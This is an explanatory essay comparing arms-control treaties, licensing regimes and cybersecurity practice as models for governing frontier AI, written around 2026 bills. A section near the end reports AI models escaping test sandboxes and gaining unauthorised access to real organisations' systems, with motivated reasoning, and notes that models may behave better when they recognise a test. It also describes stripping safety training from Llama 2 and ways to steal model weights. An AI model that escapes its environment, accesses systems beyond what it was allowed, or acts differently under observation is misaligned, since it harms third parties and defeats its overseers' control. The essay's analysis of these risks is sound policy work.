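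Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have had to submit yearly reports on their laboratories, vaccine factories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks. Nobody checks these reports on site. A support unit of three full-time staff helps with the paperwork.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, but from 1973 it ran Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme that Wasil and colleagues say employed over 50,000 people. The programme produced huge quantities of anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned its true size only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Another, Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992.

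A conspicuous warning had come in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials suspected a leak from the laboratory, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect the site, and the programme continued for more than a decade.

In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group of experts, VEREX, to study possible verification methods, and negotiations on an inspection protocol followed. The draft would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and accept visits. In 2001 the United States rejected it, and the talks collapsed. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, objected that a country violating the ban could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The US government also worried that inspectors would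 expose the secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies.

Each objection is reasonable, but they are hard to satisfy together because more intrusive inspections would catch more cheats but also expose more secrets. Vaynman and Volpe describe the same trade-off for AI. The collapse left the treaty without even a weak protocol. A limited system of visits might have missed a well-hidden weapons laboratory, but a programme with 50,000 employees would have been much harder to hide.

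### Lessons from the case studies

Wasil and colleagues compared the two bans with the IAEA, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals. For each, they asked what the agreement was for, what powers its institutions had, who governed it, and how it handled members that broke the rules. They conclude that an international AI agreement will need robust verification, and the contrast between the OPCW and the BWC is their clearest evidence.

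The difference in results may owe as much to the technology as to the treaties, because biology is harder to inspect than chemistry. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, and a mass balance can reveal that some is missing. Microbes reproduce, so somebody who keeps one vial can destroy the rest of a stockpile and grow it again, and a count of what is in the freezer proves very little. The chemical weapons ban, which has verification, also failed in Syria, although inspectors and investigators at least produced evidence that other governments could act on.

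For AI, the difference between chemical and biological weapons matters more than the average lesson from five cases. Data centres, like chemical plants, are large, commercial and possible to visit, so routine inspection could suit them. Model weights are more like microbes, because one surviving copy is enough to start again. A promise to delete a dangerous model would therefore have the same weakness as the BWC.

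The OPCW's council has seats for every region, and some of each region's seats normally go to the countries with its largest chemical industries. An AI body could similarly reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI companies and leave others for the remaining members. This might make it easier to persuade the United States and China to join, and it avoids the consensus rule that lets a single member block decisions in the Wassenaar Arrangement. It would not solve the problem of enforcement, because the OPCW, like the IAEA, ultimately depends on the Security Council and individual governments.

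### Banning AI uses by purpose

Some laws already restrict AI according to its purpose. The EU's AI Act forbids employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The same software can be legal or illegal depending on why it is used, as chlorine can.

A wider ban might forbid anyone to develop, adapt or use an AI system for making biological weapons or attacking hospitals' computers. Unlike a compute limit, which becomes less effective as algorithms improve, it would apply to a model of any size. It could also explicitly exempt protective work, as the chemical weapons ban does. This would avoid a problem with the 2013 rule on intrusion software, which restricted defenders because they need the same tools as attackers.

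The purpose is hard to determine. A factory's equipment, stocks and customers all limit what its owner can plausibly claim about it. According to the British guide, companies should expect inspectors to look at air filters, detectors and other special safety features, which a plant making nerve agents would need and a paint factory mostly wouldn't. A general-purpose model has no comparable features. The same weights can help a student understand how nerve agents affect the body, help a doctor treat a poisoning, and perhaps help someone carry one out. The quantity test has no equivalent for models either, because one harmful answer may be enough.

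With AI, the harmful intention also belongs to the user rather than the developer. A chemical company normally knows what it is producing and roughly why. An AI developer may have legitimate aims and supply a model to millions of people, any of whom can later use it for harm. Even a developer that hosts the model and can see users' requests may miss a harmful purpose, because users can lie.

In one well-known experiment, researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model so that it favoured toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some related to known chemical weapons. These were only predictions, and nobody made the substances. But switching the model from designing medicines to designing weapons took a change of settings, whereas converting a factory might have needed new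 equipment, ingredients and safety systems.

Governments could ban dangerous capabilities instead. One possible test comes from Schedule 1, which covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use. A small model trained specifically to design nerve agents might fit that description, but a general-purpose model wouldn't, however dangerous some of its answers were. The most workable approach may be to combine two measures, as the chemical regime does, by banning harmful purposes broadly and requiring developers to declare a narrower list of systems and let outsiders test them. Even this would mainly address misuse, because if a system escaped its operators' control, there might be no human with a forbidden purpose to prosecute.

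### The OPCW's advice on AI

The OPCW has begun to face this problem in its own field. In 2025 it asked a group of 15 experts to study AI. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that AI tools already help chemists plan how to make a substance and predict its properties, and could reduce the time and skill needed to design a harmful one. The experts were also concerned about automated laboratories that customers operate remotely. Someone could use AI tools together with such a laboratory to have a complex molecule made without handling the ingredients. Monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment would then give inspectors "only a partial picture".

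The experts expect signs of misuse to appear increasingly in digital records. They recommend a list of warning signs that national authorities could use, such as unusual patterns of queries, anonymous access for sensitive requests, and rapid work on new ingredients with no clear commercial reason. These signs would be used to infer purpose from behaviour, as a mass balance is used to infer it from quantities. They are weaker evidence than a mass balance, because an unusual query may come from a toxicologist or a curious teenager.

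Most of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own work, including hiring AI specialists and using AI to process declarations and search for anomalies. The language on companies is softer. The OPCW should keep a list of firms that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools anyone can use without verification, and should "attempt to raise awareness" of the risks. Possible safeguards for these firms include checking users' identities, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

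*The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) points out that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can't make an AI company submit its safety evaluations or consult it before releasing a model. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, and OPCW inspectors can enter a private factory because governments agreed to let them inspect certain chemical activities. An AI company that makes no chemicals falls outside that system. Its staff would commit a crime if they knowingly helped someone build a chemical weapon, but the treaty doesn't require the company to show that its model couldn't help someone build one.

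Companies do some of this work voluntarily. Sofi notes that Anthropic has advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, and that OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar job. He compares these employees to verification officers, except that they answer to a company that can overrule or dismiss them. He wants governments to require every developer to report its evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them.

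Governments could create that duty as they did the duties of chemical firms, by agreeing on it internationally and then passing national laws. Britain did this with its Chemical Weapons Act of 1996, after long consultation with the industry. But the OPCW would be an awkward recipient for the reports. Its own experts say it needs more AI staff, and a detailed account of how a model can help make a nerve agent would itself be dangerous. The OPCW would have to keep such an account from member governments accused of using chemical weapons.

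## Licensing and certification in reactors, aircraft and banks

Under the chemical weapons ban, a factory may operate until somebody has evidence of a forbidden purpose. Licensing reverses the burden of proof: nobody may start up a power reactor, sell a new type of airliner or take deposits from the public until a government agency has accepted evidence that they can do it safely. The agency can also revoke its permission. Governments designed these regimes for risky activities that they wanted to keep, and most see AI in much the same way.

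### Permission to run a reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors. Under its traditional procedure, a company needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. The company submits a safety analysis covering the site, the design, possible accidents and the equipment that would contain them. The commission's staff and an independent committee review the calculations, and local people can contest the application at a hearing. The operating licence lasts up to 40 years and includes detailed conditions, such as a limit on how long the reactor may run with a backup pump out of order.

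The commission also uses numerical benchmarks. One is that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. For the country's roughly 94 reactors, that means:

*94 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.0094 a year, or about one accident a century*

Engineers can't wait a century to check this, so they estimate how often each valve, pump and generator fails and combine the estimates. Experience provides a rough check. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five suffered severe core damage in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the benchmark, though the five reactors varied a lot in design.

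Resident inspectors, usually two to a site, work at the plant every day, visiting the control room, reading the logs and watching maintenance. The commission normally moves them on within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. They can still miss things, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The commission had allowed the company to postpone a shutdown needed to check for this kind of damage, and its own inspector general later found that the cost to the company had influenced the decision.

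### Certifying aircraft and investigating crashes

An airliner needs three approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate covers the individual plane. To get the type certificate, the manufacturer has to work through the ways its design could fail. The worse the result would be, the rarer the failure must be:

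| Effect of the failure | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | 1 in 1 billion |

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check all this, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The Boeing 737 MAX showed the risks of that arrangement. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would react within seconds, and important FAA officials didn't know how powerful the software had become during development. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

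A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. Congress made it fully independent in the 1970s, since an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator was at fault. The board can't fine anyone or change a rule. It publishes a probable cause and makes recommendations, which the FAA must answer. Its official reports are inadmissible in lawsuits for damages. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected their confidential reports of near misses since 1976. A pilot who promptly reports an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty.

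### Examiners inside banks

Teams of government examiners work full-time on the largest American banks. They read internal reports, question managers and rate each bank from 1 to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market swings. The ratings are confidential because a bad one could start a run on the bank. Regulators can also restrict a bank's business. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets at about $1.95 trillion. It lifted the cap in 2025.

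Bank supervision is probably the closest of these regimes to what a frontier AI company would need. A bank has no fixed design to certify, and the danger comes from decisions its managers make every week. But supervisors can find problems without getting them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had been too slow to force changes.

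### Rules that depend on the hazard

Regulators save effort by grading hazards. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three categories, mainly by how much radioactive material they hold. An accident could have serious consequences outside the site at a Category 1 facility, only within the site at Category 2, and only close to the material at Category 3. Analysts judge the hazard before giving credit for active safety systems, so an operator can't qualify for a lower category by relying on ventilation.

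Laboratories use four biosafety levels. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. Tuberculosis normally requires level 3, with controlled airflow, and Ebola requires level 4, where staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply. In 2023, Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on this scheme, with stronger protections for models that have more dangerous abilities.

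A virologist can look up the recommended biosafety level for a known microbe before ordering it, but an AI developer learns what a new model can do by testing it after at least some of the training, when the possibly hazardous model is already on the company's computers. A sensible grading scheme for AI would therefore base the protections for a training run on a cautious forecast of what the model will be able to do, and relax them only after the tests.

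### How national rules become international

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for air safety, but national authorities apply them. Since 1999 ICAO has audited those authorities, checking whether each country has adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a record of following up on problems. ICAO publishes its most serious concerns, but it can't ground an airline.

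When the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) finds fault with a country's safety oversight, other governments can restrict that country's airlines. In 2015 ICAO announced a significant safety concern about how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai carriers, and the FAA later barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore Thailand's top safety rating until 2025.

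The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, has even less formal power. Its 40 recommendations aren't a treaty. Experts from other countries evaluate how well each country follows them, and the FATF puts those with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list". Banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cut a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

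### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed doing the same for AI. An International AI Organization would certify that a country regulates its AI developers to an agreed minimum standard, but would not certify the developers themselves. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

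A country normally has little reason to punish a trading partner that breaks the rules, because it loses the trade and everyone else gets the benefit. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with an offender would then risk its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

This arrangement would also help protect secrets, because national regulators would deal with the laboratories while the international body examined the regulators. Vaynman and Volpe object that a thorough AI inspection exposes too much, but this is less of a concern when the person reading the code works for the company's own government. However, other countries would have to trust that regulator's word. For countries that can't afford a regulator, the international body could monitor companies directly as a service.

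The import ban looks like the weakest part. An unsafe airline's planes have to land at an airport, and suspicious payments usually pass through a bank, so there is a place to stop them. But a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. Online services would be easier to block, but enforcing the ban on everything else would require paperwork through whole supply chains.

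A country's size also affects how easily others can exclude it. Thailand depended more than its partners did on the air links between them, but few governments could cut off the United States or China without serious harm to themselves. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 without putting it on either list. Trager and colleagues also excluded military and intelligence systems from their scheme, and made it conditional on enough agreement about minimum standards. They thought governments could settle the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, perhaps starting with a small group. Agreeing on the standards would take longer, and the 2023 proposal left that to separate work.

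### Voluntary testing in the United States

Support for AI licensing has risen and fallen in Washington. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023, before the federal government turned against regulation. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing at the Department of Energy for any developer above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Their bill also called for a plan recommending "certification procedures" and "licensing requirements", according to the text reproduced by congress.wiki.

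Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has been evaluating models before release under agreements with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs from 2024, according to *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator* (stephenvantran, 2026). An executive order in early June called for a voluntary framework. An October article in Lawfare says the order gives the government access up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement.

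The Commerce Secretary used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which gave developers good reason to treat the testing as not fully voluntary. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, that a bill requiring government approval would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This kind of informal licence has no published standard for developers to meet and no procedure for appealing against a refusal.

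### Three bills

By December 2026 members of Congress had three serious proposals for putting this into law. Hashim and colleagues say that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the testing and how much power the results carry:

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
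|---|---|---|---|
| Leading sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican | Lori Trahan, Democrat |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verifiers |
| Release | Needs approval in advance | Model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |
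| Closest precedent | Aircraft type certificate | Bank examiners | Company auditors |

The SAFE draft goes furthest, since its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. Unlike an airliner, which can't crash until it flies, an AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

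SAFE is also the first bill to address the pace of development. CAISI could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Wells Fargo's asset cap is a fair precedent for limiting a company's growth until it controls its risks. But capability, unlike assets, has no agreed measure, so limits on compute or on automated research would be easier to check.

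The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version introduced in July, sets out the most detailed system. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and groups their developers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, also needs a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue would be in neither group, however capable its models were.

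To get a licence, a verifier must submit its proposed tests and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses the licence if a model it verified falls short, unless it found the fault and the developer ignored its advice. It can also lose the licence if technical progress makes its methods obsolete. These rules give verifiers a much stronger reason to be strict than most private auditors have.

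The thresholds are less well designed. In the July text, officials must review them every two years but can only raise them. That keeps small companies out of the regime, but as algorithms improve, developers will be able to match today's covered models with training runs that fall below the thresholds.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Three of the four kinds of incident involve no actual harm: unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Reporting these incidents is similar to aviation's practice of studying near misses, though developers would report to their regulator instead of a neutral body like NASA.

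Support for stricter rules has grown quickly. A June draft of the legislation would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while none of the December bills overrides stronger state laws. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups had asked the Senate not to override such laws, and had also asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. It is less clear that the bills will pass. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Even if SAFE passed, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately.

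### Licensing without an accident record

An aircraft engineer can support a figure of "one in a billion" with decades of data on parts and flights. The test in the July FRONTIER text is instead whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $5 billion a year and could cause an accident costing $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of the accident is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million a year and the model passes easily. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. Reasonable experts could hold either estimate, and a verifier has no accident record to show which is right.

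Counts of AI incidents are poor evidence about how often a model might help cause a catastrophe. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) reports that documented incidents rose from about 400 to over 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. But AI use also grew enormously, and most of these incidents concerned matters such as security, privacy and transparency.

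Supporters of licensing can point out that other regulators also began without an operating record. The first American licence for a privately owned power reactor dates from 1957, when engineers had very little operating experience. Regulators compensated by requiring wide safety margins, including strong containment buildings, and operators had to report faults, which helped build the record. This precedent is a good reason not to wait for better data, but it gives less support for relying on safety margins with AI. Engineers in 1957 could at least calculate how much energy and radioactive material a core might release, while nobody can calculate a similar limit on what a frontier model might do.

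*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article supporting the Obernolte–Trahan legislation, argues for private verifiers on the grounds that "the tests don't exist yet". It favours licensing organisations that can develop tests quickly over giving the whole job to CAISI. Competition might well produce better tests, but it could also produce lenient ones if developers can choose their verifier, so the scheme depends heavily on officials being willing to revoke licences.

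### Who understands the models

Officials need expertise to make that judgment, and most of it is inside the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select. The federation's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* says CAISI has precarious funding and roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's budget, but praises its evaluations as rigorous.

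Companies can use the same advantage when politicians write the rules. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. OpenAI's June blueprint would have written several state laws into federal law and then overridden the states (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

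AI companies also depend on the government. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that the government has capabilities "that no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defence. An AI company may know its model better than any official, but it can't easily judge whether an answer about nerve agents would help an attacker.

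Money would help with the rest. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, which the Cato Institute expected to cover its costs comfortably. Fees are another option, since nuclear and bank regulators get much of their funding from the companies they supervise. Placing evaluators inside companies, as SAFE would, should let them learn things that no outside test could reveal. They would need the nuclear inspectors' rotation rule, and probably a ban on going straight to work for the company they had examined.

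### Foreign and open-weight developers

A country can enforce its licensing rules on foreign companies that need something from it, such as access to its banks or runways. The July FRONTIER text covers developers in "interstate or foreign commerce", so in principle it could apply to a Chinese company selling a service to Americans. It also treats the release of a model's weights as a possible reason for a new risk assessment, which gives officials a chance to act before an American company publishes them. But a developer in another country can put its weights online without an American licence or any access to the United States.

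Strict licensing could then push customers towards models that nobody has checked. Its defenders partly answer this by arguing that the most capable models still mostly come from a few American companies, so a licence would cover many dangerous abilities when they first appear. Governments could also bar cloud providers and large businesses from running uncertified models, much as airports turn away airlines from countries with poor oversight. Banks, hospitals and public agencies would probably comply because they already answer to regulators. The rule would have little effect on someone running a downloaded model on private hardware.

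## Cybersecurity as a model that expects breaches

A licence is supposed to keep an unsafe product away from the public. Software companies have never managed this, because a large program has millions of lines of code and an attacker may need only one mistake. For a long time organisations relied mainly on a barrier around their network and trusted anyone inside it. An intruder who got past the barrier, perhaps with a stolen password, could go almost anywhere in the network.

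Security engineers now commonly plan for attackers to get in, an approach called "assume breach". Suppose a hospital clerk opens a malicious attachment that the email filter missed. The clerk's account can't install software, which stops many attacks. If this one continues, the intruder finds the booking system on a separate network from the scanners. Monitoring software detects the clerk's account copying thousands of records at night, and staff disconnect the machine. They restore damaged files from backups and work out how the email got through.

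Layers help because an attacker has to beat all of them. If each of four layers stopped 80% of attacks independently, the share that got through would be:

*0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or about one attack in 625*

Real layers are rarely independent. One administrator's password may open several of them, so the true figure is usually worse.

Recovering from a breach matters as much as preventing one. In 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled the shipping company Maersk, which then reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The malware had destroyed nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to the network, but one survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline. A planned offline backup would have preserved the directory without relying on luck.

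Detection has improved too. In the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated, the median time before anyone noticed the intruder fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. Part of that fall happened because ransomware gangs announce themselves to demand payment.

### Institutions for finding and fixing flaws

Defenders start with a threat model that describes what they need to protect, who might want it, how those people might get it and how much they could spend. A bakery and a weapons manufacturer need very different protection, and neither can afford to guard against everything.

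They also need a shared way to identify and rate flaws. In 1999 the American non-profit MITRE began a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number. Before that, two companies could warn about the same flaw under different names. A separate scoring system, CVSS, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score depends on how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, whether the attack needs a password or a victim's help, and how much damage it does.

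A high score doesn't mean that anyone will use the flaw. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends that security teams also consider whether attackers are already exploiting it, whether the affected machine is exposed, and what losing that machine would cost the business. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. AI has incident databases, but no system for numbering and scoring dangerous model behaviours is as widely used among developers as CVE numbers and scores are in cybersecurity.

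Researchers who find a software flaw usually follow "coordinated disclosure". They tell the maker privately, set a deadline, and publish the details after a fix or when the deadline passes. Telling the maker first gives it time to fix the flaw before the details reach attackers. The deadline is needed because, without one, some companies ignored reports for months. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, made 90 days a common standard after 2014.

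Emergency response teams began as a response to the Morris worm of November 1988, a self-copying program that disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) cites the worm as an early case of people losing control of a simple autonomous program. Within weeks of the attack, the US government paid for the first team, at Carnegie Mellon University, and many countries now have national teams. Banks, hospitals and power companies also run information-sharing groups, in which competitors warn one another about attacks, often without naming the victim.

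Organisations also invite attacks on themselves. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to break in. In a bug bounty, it pays anyone who reports a genuine flaw within agreed rules. The Pentagon's first bounty programme, in 2016, produced 138 valid reports for about $75,000 in rewards. Outsiders take part only if the company promises not to sue them for looking for flaws.

### Log4Shell, from report to repair

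On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to record events. Log4j treated certain text as an instruction to fetch something from another computer. An attacker who got such text into a server's log, for example by typing it into a chat box, could make the server run a hostile program.

The volunteers who maintain Log4j began work on a fix, but attackers were using the flaw by 1 December. It became public on 9 December, and the volunteers released a corrected version the next day. The flaw received the number CVE-2021-44228, the nickname Log4Shell and the maximum severity score of 10. The first fix was incomplete, and the volunteers released three more versions before the end of the month. On 17 December CISA ordered American government agencies to patch their systems or disconnect them.

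The last stage was a review by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government had recently set up on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board. Log4Shell was its first case. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, partly because many organisations didn't know which of their programs contained Log4j. In January 2025 the government dismissed the board's members.

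A patch had taken 16 days, and years later it was still not installed everywhere. Attackers have since become quicker at using that gap. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on OpenEMR, a free medical records program used by an estimated 100,000 providers, after the security firm VulnCheck published flaws in it. The flaws got their CVE numbers on 8 November 2026, and the first attacks came the next day. Over the next 23 days, decoy servers that VulnCheck had set up in seven countries recorded more than 1,000 attacks. By 4 December CISA had still not added any OpenEMR flaw to its list of exploited ones, so a hospital that relied on that list would have had no warning.

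### A dangerous behaviour, from discovery to partial fix

In July 2026 AI developers went through a similar sequence with a fault in their models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. In response, Anthropic searched its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

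*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the search eventually covered about 481 million transcripts. It found four affected evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. OpenAI's disclosure had worked like a warning in a bank information-sharing group, because another company learned from it what to look for.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both the test setup and the models. A misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access, and Anthropic had deliberately turned off their cyber safeguards for the tests. The models had also shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm while pursuing a narrow task. Anthropic planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

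Engineers can fix a misconfigured environment much as they fix Log4j, by changing a setting and checking that the escape route has closed. They can't fix the models' faults this way, because nobody can identify the weights that produce motivated reasoning and rewrite them. Developers instead train the model further and measure how often the behaviour recurs. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model was less prone to escape in controlled tests. A lower rate doesn't show that the fault is gone, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

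Anthropic had also described both faults in earlier system cards. In cybersecurity terms, these were known flaws that remained open because nobody had a complete patch. The company could still limit the damage by isolating its tests better, in line with assume-breach practice.

### Updating a hosted model and a downloaded one

A company that hosts its model can fix it more easily than the Log4j volunteers could fix their program, because the company can replace the weights or add a filter on its own computers, and every customer gets the change at once.

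Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it. The owner of unpatched ordinary software is usually the one at risk, so most owners have some reason to update. But someone running an unpatched AI model may be an attacker who prefers the version that does dangerous things, and the people harmed can't update the attacker's copy.

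Someone who has downloaded a model can also remove its safeguards. *BadLlama* (2023), by Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues, describes removing the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Defenders can still patch the software that such a model might attack, such as a hospital's records system. This is the main reason the cybersecurity approach is useful even after weights have spread, at least where the target is a computer.

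### Security levels for model weights

Theft turns a hosted model into a downloaded one. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study for RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software to bribing staff. They then defined five security levels according to the attackers that each level should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the attempt |
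|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, with up to $1 billion |

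The budget for an attempt is ten or a hundred times larger at each level, so a company that can resist criminals may still be easy for a state to rob. For the lower levels, the RAND study recommends keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and hiring outside teams to try to steal them. Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 was out of reach in 2024 and that reaching it would require help from government security agencies.

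Limits on outgoing data are one of the more useful measures because weights are large files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. The minimum time to copy it out is:

*Time = size of the file ÷ permitted rate of outgoing data*

The theft takes a little over two hours at 125 megabytes a second, an ordinary fast connection, and nearly 12 days at 1 megabyte a second. Twelve days is about as long as the median intruder in Mandiant's data goes unnoticed. The limit gives the monitoring system more time to detect the theft, though it doesn't keep the thief out. It helps less if the thief can compress the file, send it by another route or carry it out on a disk.

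Companies publish little about their security, partly because details would help attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic said its protections for Claude Opus 4 should stop most criminal groups, but it did not claim this for state programmes that specifically targeted the company. It was therefore aiming for roughly level 3. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable that July thought security at many laboratories was still closer to that of a university or start-up. They warned that a company might not notice a theft until somebody else told it.

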